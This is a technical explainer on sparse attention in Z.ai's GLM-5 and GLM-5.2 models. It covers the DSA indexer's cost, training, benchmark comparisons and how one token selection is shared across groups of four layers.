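Selecting individual tokens appears to matter for accuracy. *HISA* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaced GLM-5's selection of 2,048 individual tokens with 16 blocks of 128 tokens, which gives the same total. The average score on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, fell from 46.0 to 42.7, and the score on its artificial retrieval tasks fell from 68.8 to 60.5. But Z.ai had trained GLM-5 to work with individual tokens, and a model trained with blocks from the start might lose less.

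### The cost that remains quadratic

For a text of L tokens, DSA reduces the comparisons in each main head from about L²/2 to at most L × k, where k is the number of tokens selected for each token (2,048). At the limit of 1,048,576 tokens, this is a 256-fold reduction, from about 550 billion comparisons to 2.1 billion. But the indexer has to score every earlier token to make the selection, so its own comparisons still grow with L².

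The indexer is practical to run because each of its comparisons is small. It performs 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications for each pair of tokens. During decoding, the main heads perform 64 × (576 + 512) = 69,632. Each head uses 576 to compute the score and 512 to average the compressed vectors. The indexer therefore needs about a seventeenth as many multiplications, and it can use less precise 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster.

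The dimensions in the configuration file give the following numbers of multiplications for generating one token, in a layer that has its own indexer:

| Earlier tokens | Plain attention | Indexer | Attention on selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.29 billion | 0.02 billion | 0.14 billion |
| 131,072 | 9.1 billion | 0.54 billion | 0.14 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 73 billion | 4.3 billion | 0.14 billion |

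By this count, the indexer requires more computation than the attention step once the text is longer than about 35,000 tokens, and 30 times as much at one million tokens.

Measured times show the same trend, but with a later crossover. Zan, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan timed DSA in the decode phase in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026). The indexer took 26 percent of the combined time at 4K tokens, 61 percent at 128K and 90 percent at 1,024K. The two parts took equal time at about 100,000 tokens.

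Attention on the selected tokens takes longer than its small number of multiplications suggests, because the tokens are scattered through memory. Chips read memory fastest in long continuous stretches, but here they have to fetch 2,048 separate vectors of 1,152 bytes each. Zan and colleagues estimate that this uses only about 4.5 percent of their chips' memory speed. These scattered reads probably help explain why *GLM-5* puts the saving in attention computation at only 1.5 to 2 times for long texts, far less than the reduction in multiplications alone would imply.

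The indexer is the bottleneck with long contexts, so several groups have tried to reduce its computation. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, reuses one layer's selection in other layers, as GLM-5.2 does. Xu and colleagues score blocks of 128 tokens before applying the indexer only to tokens in the 64 highest-scoring blocks. In DeepSeek-V3.2, with 128K-token prompts on eight NVIDIA H200 chips, this raised throughput from 5,868 to 9,712 tokens per second. *MISA* (2026) describes a version that uses only 8 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 64 indexer heads for each token.

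These shortcuts can miss tokens that the full indexer would select. Xu and colleagues found that the overlap between the two selections fell from 97 percent near the beginning of a text to 79 percent at about 18,000 tokens. The problem is likely to be worse near GLM-5.2's context limit. *AttentionIndex* (2026) reports a test on GLM-5.3 with texts of about one million tokens, in which each method could pass 24K candidates to the final selection. The block method recovered 67 percent of the full indexer's choices, and the paper's own method recovered 90 percent.

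### Adding DSA to a trained model

An untrained indexer selects tokens at random, and a model that could attend only to random tokens would learn very little from long texts. DeepSeek therefore added DSA to a model it had already trained with dense attention, in which each token attends to all earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes two stages for adding it.

During the warm-up, the model continues to read everything and its weights stay fixed, while the indexer learns to predict where the attention goes. For each token, the training software adds up the attention shares from all the main heads and rescales them to a total of one. This gives a target share pₛ for every earlier token s. The software also converts the indexer's scores into shares qₛ and measures how far they are from the target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

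loss = Σₛ pₛ log(pₛ / qₛ).

The loss is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. DeepSeek ran 1,000 steps of this, with 2.1 billion tokens in total.

In the second stage, sparse training, the model attends only to the selected tokens, and all its weights adapt to this. The main model learns only from its next-token prediction errors, while the indexer still learns only from the attention shares. The indexer's loss now covers only the selected tokens, so it can't correct the indexer for leaving out an important one, which makes a good warm-up important.

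Z.ai followed the same procedure with GLM-5 but used far less data for the second stage:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Texts per warm-up step | 16 of 128K tokens | 14 of 202,752 tokens |
| Warm-up tokens | 2.1 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Sparse training tokens | 943.7 billion | 20 billion |

Z.ai found that about a forty-seventh as much training as DeepSeek used was enough to match the original MLA model. Meituan's results make this more plausible. Zan and colleagues switched two models to their variant of DSA for the last third of long-context training, which was about 67 billion tokens for the smaller model and 40 billion for the larger. Both performed about as well as versions with dense attention. DeepSeek may have used much more training than it needed, or some of that training may have improved the model in ways unrelated to DSA.

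### Z.ai's tests of DSA and the alternatives

Z.ai compared GLM-5's base model before and after the conversion on four tests with 128K tokens of text. Two are needle tests, where the model must find facts planted in long filler text. The other two use questions from SQuAD, which can be answered from a single passage, and from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages.

| Test at 128K tokens | Dense MLA | DSA |
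|---|---|---|
| Needles, several questions (MQ-NIAH) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Needles, several values (MV-NIAH) | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA | 66.3 | 63.0 |

The gain of 6.3 points on SQuAD is as surprising as the drop of 3.3 on HotpotQA. Ignoring irrelevant text could help a model a little, but the DSA version was also trained on 20 billion more tokens, and scores on such tests vary by chance. After Z.ai fine-tuned both versions on the same data, they tied in training loss and on Z.ai's benchmarks.

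Z.ai also tested alternatives to DSA on GLM-9B, an older and much smaller model with 40 layers. These included sliding-window attention, in which each token reads only the most recent 4,096 tokens, and Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Gated DeltaNet keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each new token, instead of caching every token, so the work grows in proportion to the text's length. Z.ai also tested SimpleGDN, its own simplified version of Gated DeltaNet, which reuses more of the trained weights.

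Each variant kept full attention in half the layers. For sliding windows, Z.ai tried both simply alternating the layers and using a pattern found by searching for the layers where full attention matters most. Without further training, the alternating version's score on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks, fell from 75.3 to 6.5 at 128K tokens. The searched pattern scored 54.0.

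Z.ai then trained each variant on another 190 billion tokens and ran three more tests at 128K. MRCR requires finding one of several similar passages in a long conversation, HELMET-ICL requires learning a task from many examples in the prompt, and RepoQA requires finding a function in a large body of code.

| Variant | RULER | MRCR | HELMET-ICL | RepoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in all layers | 75.28 | 35.39 | 77.36 | 65.83 |
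| Sliding windows, alternating | 44.93 | 28.83 | 63.52 | 39.33 |
| Sliding windows, searched pattern | 69.59 | 33.58 | 74.60 | 51.17 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.00 | 30.22 | 74.84 | 56.17 |
| SimpleGDN | 67.03 | 31.27 | 81.84 | 58.50 |

Every variant lost at least 5.7 points on RULER and 7.3 on RepoQA, which both depend on finding exact details. A window excludes anything too far back, and a fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a long text. SimpleGDN did better than full attention on HELMET-ICL, where the general pattern in the examples matters more than any single example.

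Z.ai tested DSA on a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters and already had MLA. The warm-up alone reduced the RULER score at 128K tokens from 79.21 to 71.35. After 150 billion tokens of joint training, the DSA version scored higher than the original by 0.86 points at 16K, 0.49 at 32K and 1.72 at 64K, but 0.35 points lower at 128K.

DSA did far better than the alternatives, even though Z.ai applied it to every layer. But the comparison involves two different models. Z.ai also trained the GLM-9B variants on texts of at most 64K tokens, which put them at a disadvantage at 128K. At 64K, SimpleGDN was 3.6 points behind full attention on RULER, less than half the gap at 128K. These trials exaggerate the difference, but the ranking is probably right, since DSA nearly matched full attention at both lengths.

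### Whether DSA is lossless

DSA has no distance limit and never deletes a token, so the model can read any part of the text if the indexer selects it. *GLM-5* calls DSA "lossless by construction" on the grounds that it doesn't discard any long-range dependencies. However, the model uses only the selected tokens when processing each new token, which generally changes the result.

The size of the change follows from the attention formula. Let m be the total share of attention that the unselected tokens would have received. Let s be the weighted average of the selected tokens' values, and u the weighted average of the others. Then

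output with all tokens: (1 − m)s + mu

output with selected tokens only: s

difference: m(u − s).

The standard formula never gives a token a share of exactly zero, so m is always positive when the model leaves something out. In the earlier example, "keys" and "old" receive 72 percent of the attention from "cabinet", so m would be 0.28 if the model read only those two. In a real model, a few tokens often receive nearly all the attention, and m is then tiny. But a head that spread its attention evenly over 100,000 tokens would lose 98 percent of it if the model read only 2,048 of them. DSA is therefore a different calculation from dense attention, not just a faster way to do the same one. *LongStraw* makes a related point, that the 2,048 selected positions "define the operator, not merely its memory layout".

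Z.ai's own trial with GLM-4.7-Flash is the clearest evidence that the method is not lossless by construction. The main weights did not change during the warm-up, so the drop of almost eight points at 128K came from reading only the selected tokens. The model recovered because Z.ai trained it to work with the selection. The remaining deficit of 0.35 points is too small to mean much, and the 3.3 points on HotpotQA could also be chance, although selection might be expected to harm a task that combines scattered facts. "Nearly lossless after training" would be a fair description of these results.

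The best independent comparison is by Zan and colleagues, who trained versions of a Meituan model with dense MLA and with DSA. The model has 69 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. They used HELMET, a broad set of long-text tasks:

| Task | Dense MLA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling planted facts | 98.83 | 99.13 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 64.61 | 65.10 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 71.34 | 70.73 |
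| Questions about long documents | 44.03 | 42.98 |
| Answering with citations | 35.83 | 36.91 |
| Summarising | 36.38 | 36.78 |
| Average | 58.50 | 58.60 |

In a second experiment, with training texts of 128K tokens, dense attention averaged 55.88 and DSA averaged 56.10. Ranking passages was the only task on which DSA did worse both times, by 0.6 and 1.7 points. The task requires comparing many parts of a text, so DSA might have a real weakness there. But Meituan's variant, which chooses only half of its tokens freely and fills the rest with recent tokens and the first few of the text, beat dense attention on the same task with a score of 72.64. On eleven general tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, neither version was consistently better.

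Other tests are less informative about how much quality is lost to sparsity. DeepSeek cites an outside long-text evaluation, AA-LCR, in which its first DSA model scored four points higher than its dense predecessor. Xu and colleagues and *MISA* both report near-perfect results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on needle tests up to 128K tokens, but neither includes a dense version for comparison. Needle tests also suit DSA, because the model needs only a few tokens and they stand out from the filler.

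None of these comparisons used GLM-5.2, and outsiders can't make a direct comparison because Z.ai hasn't published a version of that model with dense attention. At the model's full context length of one million tokens, the indexer chooses from eight times as many tokens as in Z.ai's 128K tests but can still keep only 2,048. Good results at 128K therefore don't establish that the selection works equally well at one million.

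### Why reinforcement learning needed a deterministic selection

DSA caused an unexpected problem in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. Z.ai uses one program, the inference engine, to generate the attempts, and another, the training engine, to recalculate each token's probability and adjust the weights. The method assumes that both engines run the same model, so with the same weights they should compute nearly the same probabilities.

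With DSA, small differences between the engines can change which tokens the model reads. If the tokens ranked 2,048th and 2,049th have almost the same score, a rounding difference or a different way of resolving ties can swap them. The model then reads a different set of tokens, which changes the output of that layer and the input of every later one. Some fast implementations of this selection, known as a top-k operation, are also non-deterministic. They can return different results for the same scores because parts of the chip work in parallel and finish in varying order.

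Z.ai's training formula already partly protected against such mismatches. For each token, the software divides the probability from the training engine by the one from the inference engine, and ignores the token if the ratio is below one half or above two. This removes the worst cases, but if the selections differ often, it also removes much of what the model could learn from.

With the non-deterministic operations, performance fell drastically after a few training steps. The entropy of the model's predictions also dropped sharply, meaning the model became much more certain of its next token and its attempts became less varied. Z.ai solved the problem by using PyTorch's standard top-k function in the training engine. This function is slightly slower but returns the same selection each time. *GLM-5* reports substantial gains from the change but gives no figures. Z.ai also froze the indexer's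 weights during reinforcement learning, which sped up training and kept the indexer stable.

Z.ai could instead have recorded the selection during generation and reused it in training. Developers do this for mixture-of-experts routers, which requires recording only eight experts per token in each layer. DSA would require recording 2,048 positions. If each position takes four bytes and all 78 layers make their own selection, the record takes about 640 KB per token, or 64 GB for a single attempt of 100,000 tokens. Z.ai rejected this as impractical because of the storage and the traffic between the two engines.

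## How four layers share one token selection

DSA puts an indexer in every layer to reduce the computation that attention needs, but each indexer compares every new token with all the text before it. In a model of GLM-5.2's dimensions, 78 indexers would perform about 335 billion multiplications to generate one token at the end of a million-token text, compared with about 40 billion for the active parameters. GLM-5.2 therefore runs an indexer in only about one layer in four, and the layers in between attend to the tokens that the most recent indexer selected.

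### Neighbouring layers select nearly the same tokens

Bai and colleagues ran 768 texts of 200,000 tokens each through a DSA version of GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model with 47 layers. They counted how many of the 2,048 selected tokens each pair of layers had in common. Adjacent layers shared 70 to 100 percent, while two random selections from a text of that length would share about 1 percent.

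Neighboring layers probably select similar tokens because each layer adds its output to a token's vector instead of replacing the vector. The next indexer therefore receives nearly the same input and gives similar scores. The changes add up over many layers, and the earliest and latest layers had at most 40 percent of their selections in common. The selection shifted sharply at a few boundaries but stayed much the same within some stretches of the network, such as layers 17 to 30.

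### Choosing which indexers to keep

Bai and colleagues used this overlap in IndexCache, a method they published in March 2026. It divides the layers into full and shared layers. A full layer runs its own indexer and stores the selected positions in a temporary buffer. A shared layer has no indexer and uses the positions from the nearest full layer before it. The first layer has to be full because it has no earlier positions to reuse. Each new full layer overwrites the buffer, so the method needs no extra memory.

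The simplest pattern keeps the indexers at regular intervals, for example in every fourth layer. Some layers depend on their own selection much more than others, though, so a regular pattern can remove an important indexer and keep a redundant one. For models that are already trained, Bai and colleagues find a better pattern with a greedy search:

1. Start with an indexer in every layer and a fixed set of sample texts.
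2. Turn one full layer into a shared one, measure how well the model predicts the next tokens in the samples, and undo the change.
3. Do the same for every other full layer except the first layer of the model.
4. Make permanent the change that harmed the predictions least.
5. Repeat from step 2 until enough indexers are gone.

Running this search to the end takes 46 + 45 + … + 1 = 1,081 runs over the samples for a 47-layer model, and 3,003 for GLM-5's 78 layers. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the search found about 20 indexers that were easy to remove. Keeping a quarter of the indexers means removing 35, which is about as far as the method can go without damage, because the indexers left at that point were critical.

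Bai and colleagues also tried a search that needed less compute. It compared each layer's attention output under its own token selection with its output under a borrowed one, and chose the pattern with the greatest total similarity. With half the indexers, this pattern averaged 49.8 on three long-text tests, below the 50.7 from keeping every second indexer and the 54.0 from keeping all of them. Two outputs can be almost identical even though the borrowed selection lacks a few critical tokens, and the error then affects every later layer. The greedy search avoids this by measuring the final prediction.

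### Results without training

Bai and colleagues tested both kinds of pattern on five long-text benchmarks and on four others that cover reasoning, programming and instruction following. One of the long-text benchmarks, GraphWalks, fills the prompt with a list of connections between points, and the model has to trace routes through them.

| Indexers kept | Pattern | Long-text average | GraphWalks | RULER | Reasoning average |
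|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 50.2 | 49.6 | 87.9 | 74.6 |
| Half | Uniform | 47.4 | 46.6 | 83.6 | 74.3 |
| Half | Searched | 50.3 | 49.5 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| A quarter | Uniform | 43.0 | 37.2 | 79.2 | 73.8 |
| A quarter | Searched | 49.9 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 74.9 |
| An eighth | Uniform | 35.3 | 33.1 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| An eighth | Searched | 46.1 | 43.8 | 82.0 | 73.7 |

With a quarter of the indexers, the score on long texts fell by 7.2 points under the uniform pattern but only 0.3 under the searched pattern. Reasoning scores barely changed with either pattern. Those tests have short prompts, so the model leaves out less text and a poor selection does less harm. Bai and colleagues suggest that removing indexers may even help reasoning a little, because the searched pattern raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 91.0 to 92.6. That gain is about half a problem out of 30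 and could easily be chance.

The same test on GLM-5 is closer to GLM-5.2, which has the same dimensions:

| Indexers kept | Pattern | Average | MRCR | GraphWalks | LongBench v2 | RULER | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 78.4 | 71.1 | 92.7 | 64.5 | 97.7 | 66.2 |
| Half | Uniform | 78.1 | 72.8 | 90.2 | 65.1 | 97.6 | 64.6 |
| Half | Searched | 78.7 | 72.3 | 90.8 | 66.0 | 97.3 | 67.2 |
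| A quarter | Uniform | 72.7 | 65.8 | 74.9 | 62.2 | 96.2 | 64.6 |
| A quarter | Searched | 78.0 | 70.8 | 90.3 | 63.7 | 97.6 | 67.6 |

Most of the loss was on GraphWalks. With uniform sharing at one quarter, the GraphWalks score fell from 92.7 to 74.9, while the RULER score fell by only 1.5 points. Tracing a route requires many facts scattered across the text, and one missing connection can make the answer wrong. RULER's planted facts are much easier to select. Even the searched patterns scored about two points below the original on GraphWalks, which isn't visible in the averages.

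For GLM-5, Bai and colleagues recommend the milder pattern, which keeps 40 of the 78 indexers. It is very uneven, with runs of up to six shared layers and runs of up to six full ones. *GLM 5.1*, SGLang's guide to running that model on its open-source inference engine, lists the pattern as an option. The guide describes the loss of accuracy as small but recommends leaving the option off for rigorous accuracy tests.

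### Training one indexer for several layers

An ordinary DSA indexer learns to predict the attention of its own layer. If four layers are going to use its selection, it can instead learn from all four. In IndexCache's training method, the software compares the indexer's predicted shares with the attention shares in each of the four layers, using the same measure of distance as ordinary DSA training, and averages the results:

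loss = ¼ Σⱼ Σₛ pⱼₛ log(pⱼₛ / qₛ)

Here pⱼₛ is the share of attention that layer j gives to token s, and qₛ is the share the indexer predicts. The logarithm splits into log pⱼₛ and −log qₛ, and only the second term depends on the indexer. Training can therefore reduce only the part

−Σₛ p̄ₛ log qₛ, where p̄ₛ = ¼ Σⱼ pⱼₛ.

This is the loss for a single layer whose attention is the average of the four layers' attention. Fitting the indexer to the four layers separately changes the indexer exactly as fitting it to their average would. Bai and colleagues fit it to the layers separately to save memory, because the software then has to pass only the indexer's predictions to the next layer, not the attention shares as well.

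Selecting tokens by their average attention across the four layers can drop a token that matters a lot to one of them. Suppose one token gets 40 percent of the attention in one layer and none in the other three, while another gets 12 percent in all four. The averages are 10 and 12 percent. With room for only one token, a perfectly trained indexer would select the second, and one layer would lose 40 percent of its attention. With 2,048 places, such conflicts are less severe but still occur. The main model also adapts during the later stage of training, when the shared layers learn to work with the tokens they receive.

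Bai and colleagues tried this on the 30-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 warm-up steps and 4,000 steps of sparse training on texts of up to 200,000 tokens. They gave the version with all its indexers the same training, so its scores differ slightly from those in the earlier test.

| Indexers kept | Pattern | Long-text average | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 51.0 | 74.2 |
| Half | Uniform | 51.6 | 74.5 |
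| Half | Searched | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Half, each trained only for its own layer | Uniform | 49.8 | 74.5 |
| A quarter | Uniform | 50.6 | 74.1 |

With one quarter of the indexers kept, uniform sharing lowered the score by 7.2 points without training and by 0.4 with it. During training, the layers that had depended on their own indexers adapted to working without them. Training also made the search for a sharing pattern unnecessary, since the uniform pattern then did at least as well as the searched one.

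The evidence for the special loss is weaker. Training each indexer only for its own layer lowered the long-text average by 1.8 points, but about two thirds of that came from one benchmark, AA-LCR, where the score fell from 49.8 to 44.0. Bai and colleagues ran this comparison only with half the indexers kept. With a quarter kept, each indexer serves twice as many layers, so the choice of loss probably matters more.

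### How much faster the 30-billion model became

On a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, keeping a quarter of the indexers gave these results:

| Text length | Prefill, all indexers | Prefill, a quarter | Decode, all indexers | Decode, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 s | 0.45 s | 73.5 tokens/s | 91.0 tokens/s |
| 60,000 | 3.38 s | 2.59 s | 67.0 tokens/s | 89.5 tokens/s |
| 120,000 | 8.57 s | 5.66 s | 63.0 tokens/s | 88.0 tokens/s |
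| 200,000 | 19.5 s | 10.7 s | 58.0 tokens/s | 86.0 tokens/s |

At 200,000 tokens, prefill was 1.82 times as fast and decode was 1.48 times as fast. Decode also slowed much less as the text grew. When each chip served as many requests as its memory could hold, total output at that length rose from 197 to 297 tokens per second.

Bai and colleagues report that the indexers take 81 percent of prefill time at 200,000 tokens, but their measured times are more consistent with about 60 percent. Removing three quarters of the indexers cut prefill time from 19.5 seconds to 10.7. If the indexers' share were 81 percent, it would have fallen to 7.7 seconds. The 13.7 seconds they measured with half the indexers also fits a share of about 60 percent. The higher figure may come from a profile that left out other delays.

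On GLM-5, keeping a quarter of the indexers made both prefill and decode at least 1.3 times as fast for texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

### The pattern in GLM-5.2

Z.ai calls GLM-5.2's version IndexShare. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai introduced sharing in mid-training, with texts of 128K tokens, so that the retained indexers and the layers that depend on them could adapt to each other. Raschka lists Tencent's Hy4 as a later model with the same design.

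The four layers share only the list of selected positions. In the sentence about the old cabinet, a full layer might select the second and fifth tokens, "keys" and "old". The next three layers also use those two tokens, but each reads its own cache entries for them and computes its own attention weights, as Raschka explains. One layer can therefore give most of the weight to "keys" while the next gives more to "old". None of the three can attend to "cabinet" if the full layer did not select it.

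Descriptions of the exact pattern differ. SemiAnalysis describes one full layer followed by three shared ones across all 78 layers, which would make 20 indexers. Raschka mentions a few exceptions at the beginning. The number of parameters settles the question, because an indexer has a known size. minghang_c (2026), in *GLM5 TensorCast 适配设计*, a design document for simulating the model with Huawei's MindStudio tools, lists its parts, and the configuration file gives their dimensions:

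| Part of the indexer | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Table for the queries | 2,048 × 4,096 = 8,388,608 |
| Table for the keys | 6,144 × 128 = 786,432 |
| Table for the head weights | 6,144 × 32 = 196,608 |
| Normalisation | 256 |
| Total | 9,371,904 |

The released parameter total comes out exactly with 22 such indexers, 21 in the main model and one in the MTP layer.

A pattern that fits has indexers in layers 1, 2 and 3, then in every fourth layer from 7 to 75. The first two layers select only for themselves, and the other 76 form 19 groups of four. This also matches the configuration file, which sets an interval of four and an offset of three. An error in an early layer passes through nearly the whole network, and Bai and colleagues found early layers especially vulnerable to a wrong selection. The extra indexers at the start guard against this and add little computation.

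Sharing also saves a little memory because, as minghang_c notes, only full layers need to store indexer keys. Every layer still needs its own attention entries. For each token, the model caches 78 × 576 numbers for attention and 21 × 128 for the indexers, or 47,616 in total. With 78 indexers it would cache 54,912, so sharing reduces the cache by 13 percent.

### Rebuilding the 2.9-fold saving

Z.ai reports that IndexShare reduces the FLOPs per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of one million tokens. The configuration file gives enough information to check this. At two FLOPs per multiplication, the work for one new token at the limit of 1,048,576 is, in billions of FLOPs:

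| Work | 78 indexers | 21 indexers |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 82 | 81 |
| Attention on the selected tokens | 22 | 22 |
| Indexer comparisons | 670 | 180 |
| Total | 774 | 283 |

This gives a 2.7-fold saving. If exactly a quarter of the indexers remained (19.5 instead of 21), the total would be 270 billion and the saving 2.9-fold. Z.ai may have used that exact fraction or counted the attention step slightly differently, but its figure is sound either way.

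The saving depends heavily on the length of the text, because only the indexer comparisons grow with it:

| Earlier tokens | 78 indexers | 21 indexers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 125 billion | 108 billion | 1.2-fold |
| 131,072 | 188 billion | 125 billion | 1.5-fold |
| 1,048,576 | 774 billion | 283 billion | 2.7-fold |

However long the text, the saving cannot exceed 78/21, or 3.7-fold. The figures apply only to the last token of a text of the given length. Tokens near the beginning have little text before them to search, so the average saving over a whole prompt of one million tokens is about 2.3-fold.

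### Why the saving in time is different

Decode speed usually depends on memory reads, and sharing reduces these much less than it reduces FLOPs. With weights and indexer keys stored as 8-bit numbers, generating one token at the context limit requires reading about 41 billion bytes of weights, plus 10.5 billion bytes of indexer keys with 78 indexers or 2.8 billion with 21. Sharing therefore reduces the total only 1.2-fold, from about 51 to 43 billion bytes. The benefit is larger when a chip serves many users at once, because they can share much of the reading of weights but each has separate indexer keys.

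FLOPs also leave out some of the indexer's work, because picking the 2,048 highest of a million scores involves comparing and moving numbers, with hardly any arithmetic. LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) describes a new program that cut the time for this step at one million tokens from 372 to 37 microseconds per indexer. With the old program, 78 indexers would have spent 29 milliseconds on this step in each pass through the model, while 21 indexers spent 8. With the new one, the times are about 3 and 0.8 milliseconds. The new program therefore reduced the time that sharing saves on this step from 21 milliseconds to about 2.

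In other cases sharing saves more time than expected from the FLOPs alone. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) timed the indexers of DeepSeek-V3.2 during decoding on eight chips. All 61 indexers took a total of 48.7 milliseconds per token at a context length of 8K tokens and 49.6 at 128K, although the number of comparisons had grown sixteenfold. Most of the time must have gone into fixed overhead, such as starting each small step on the chip. Keeping only 16 indexers reduced the total to 14.3 milliseconds at 8K, where sharing saves few FLOPs.

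The best measurement for GLM-5.2 itself comes from LMSYS, which ran it and GLM-5.1 on the same version of SGLang. The test replayed 13-turn programming sessions that began with about 80,000 tokens. GLM-5.2 generated text about 1.4 times as fast for a single user and produced about 1.3 times as many tokens per chip. By the count above, sharing cuts FLOPs at that length by a factor of 1.3. The close match is partly a coincidence, because GLM-5.2 also drafts upcoming tokens more accurately, and LMSYS did not measure the two improvements separately.

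### What Z.ai has not shown

Z.ai has not published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with and without sharing. The evidence that sharing preserves quality comes from the 30-billion-parameter model, which Bai and colleagues trained with sharing, and from GLM-5, which they tested without such training.

Z.ai has also not stated which loss it used to train the shared indexers. The averaged loss is the most likely one. In March, Bai and colleagues announced plans to apply their training method to GLM-5, and they recommend uniform patterns for models trained that way. GLM-5.2's pattern is almost uniform, and without suitable training that pattern would probably have lowered scores on long texts by several points.

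Text length is a larger concern. Wang and colleagues tested untrained sharing on GLM-5, dividing the layers as GLM-5.2's parameters imply, into two separate layers and 19 groups of four. They used RULER at six lengths, with 1,300 examples at each. LatentIndex, in the last row, is their own method.

| Version of GLM-5 | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Average of six lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indexers | 98.07 | 97.41 | 97.40 | 96.74 | 97.48 |
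| One selection for four layers | 97.73 | 96.92 | 95.70 | 90.15 | 95.91 |
| LatentIndex | 97.89 | 97.36 | 97.42 | 96.81 | 97.45 |

The average of 95.91 is close to the 96.2 that Bai and colleagues measured for uniform sharing on GLM-5, but the loss from sharing rose from 0.3 points at 4K to 6.6 at 128K. As the text grows, the 2,048 selected tokens come from a larger pool, and the layers of a group overlap less in which tokens they would select. Training should recover most of this loss at the lengths it covers. However, GLM-5.2 accepts texts eight times as long as the longest in this test, and Z.ai has published nothing that isolates the effect of sharing at those lengths.

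### Sharing a representation instead of a selection

LatentIndex applies the idea of MLA to the indexers. Each layer makes its own token selection, but the layers in a group of four share the data used to make it. The model computes one compressed vector per token in the group's first layer and stores it for all four. Each layer has its own matrix for turning that vector into an indexer key, though, as in MLA, the software never has to rebuild the keys. Each layer then ranks the tokens by its own scores.

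Wang and colleagues added this to finished models without changing their weights. They ran about 655,000 tokens of sample text through each model and used regression to find the matrices that best reproduced the original indexer keys. In GLM-5, the shared vector has 256 numbers and replaces four keys of 128 numbers each, which halves the indexer cache within a group. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the whole indexer cache shrank by 61 percent.

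They also measured recall, the attention captured by the selected tokens as a percentage of the most that any 2,048 tokens could capture, averaged over all heads. On GLM-5 at 128K, recall was 94.3 percent with all the indexers, 91.6 percent with a shared selection and 93.1 percent with LatentIndex. The drop from sharing came from the layers without an indexer, since the layers with one keep their own selection.

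In this basic form, LatentIndex saves memory but not computation, because every layer scores the whole text again, in GLM-5 using vectors twice as long as the original keys. Wang and colleagues therefore added a version in which the first layer of a group scores the whole text and passes on 8,192 candidates. The other three layers score only those candidates and select their own 2,048. On DeepSeek-V3.2 at 128K, this version took 20.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 13.4 for a shared selection and 49.6 for ordinary DSA. Its average recall was 93.2 percent, compared with 91.5 for a shared selection and 94.4 for ordinary DSA.

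With GLM-5's vector sizes, GLM-5.2 would need about 450 billion FLOPs per token under the candidate version at a context length of one million tokens. That is 60 percent more than with IndexShare but far less than the 774 billion without sharing.

Most of these comparisons test LatentIndex against untrained sharing, which GLM-5.2 does not use. Wang and colleagues also trained both methods on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model whose 27 layers they divided into groups of three. They trained each shared indexer on the attention of all three layers it served, as in IndexCache's training method. Late in the warm-up, while the main model's weights were still fixed, the shared indexers' recall was 4.4 to 4.7 points below that of ordinary DSA, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points for LatentIndex. Training on all three layers' attention is evidently not enough to make one selection suit them equally well.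 The main model adapted during the sparse training that followed, but its prediction errors were still generally higher with a shared selection than with LatentIndex. Wang and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the trained models, so it is unclear how much this difference would matter in use.

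## How the context window grew to one million tokens

Z.ai's repository page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* describes GLM-5.2's million-token context as "solid". This could mean that the model accepts a million tokens, that it can find a particular fact in them, or that it can do work that depends on many parts of the text, such as changing a function that a dozen files use. A model can have the first ability without the second, or the second without the third. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore defines a model's effective context length as the longest input at which it still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. A model's effective context can be much shorter for editing code than for looking up facts.

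In its launch post, quoted by The Decoder, Z.ai acknowledges that a million-token context is "easy to claim" but much harder to keep reliable in real engineering work.

How much text a model accepts depends mostly on settings. A host can set a lower limit than the one in GLM-5.2's configuration file. The hosting company Featherless, for example, lists the model with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Researchers can also go above an advertised limit. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) ran a related Z.ai model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on texts of up to 10 million tokens.

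### How the model encodes position

Attention compares the contents of vectors, so without position information it could not distinguish a word four places back from the same word 400,000 places back. Like most current models, GLM-5.2 gets this information from rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Of the 256 numbers in each head's query and key, 64 carry position. The software treats them as 32 pairs and each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns each arrow in proportion to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair:

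turn per token: θᵢ = base^(−2i/64) radians, for i = 0, 1, …, 31

tokens per full turn: λᵢ = 2π × base^(2i/64)

The base is a fixed number that the developer chooses. When a head compares a query at position m with a key at position s, pair i adds this amount to the result:

|qᵢ| × |kᵢ| × cos(φᵢ + (m − s)θᵢ)

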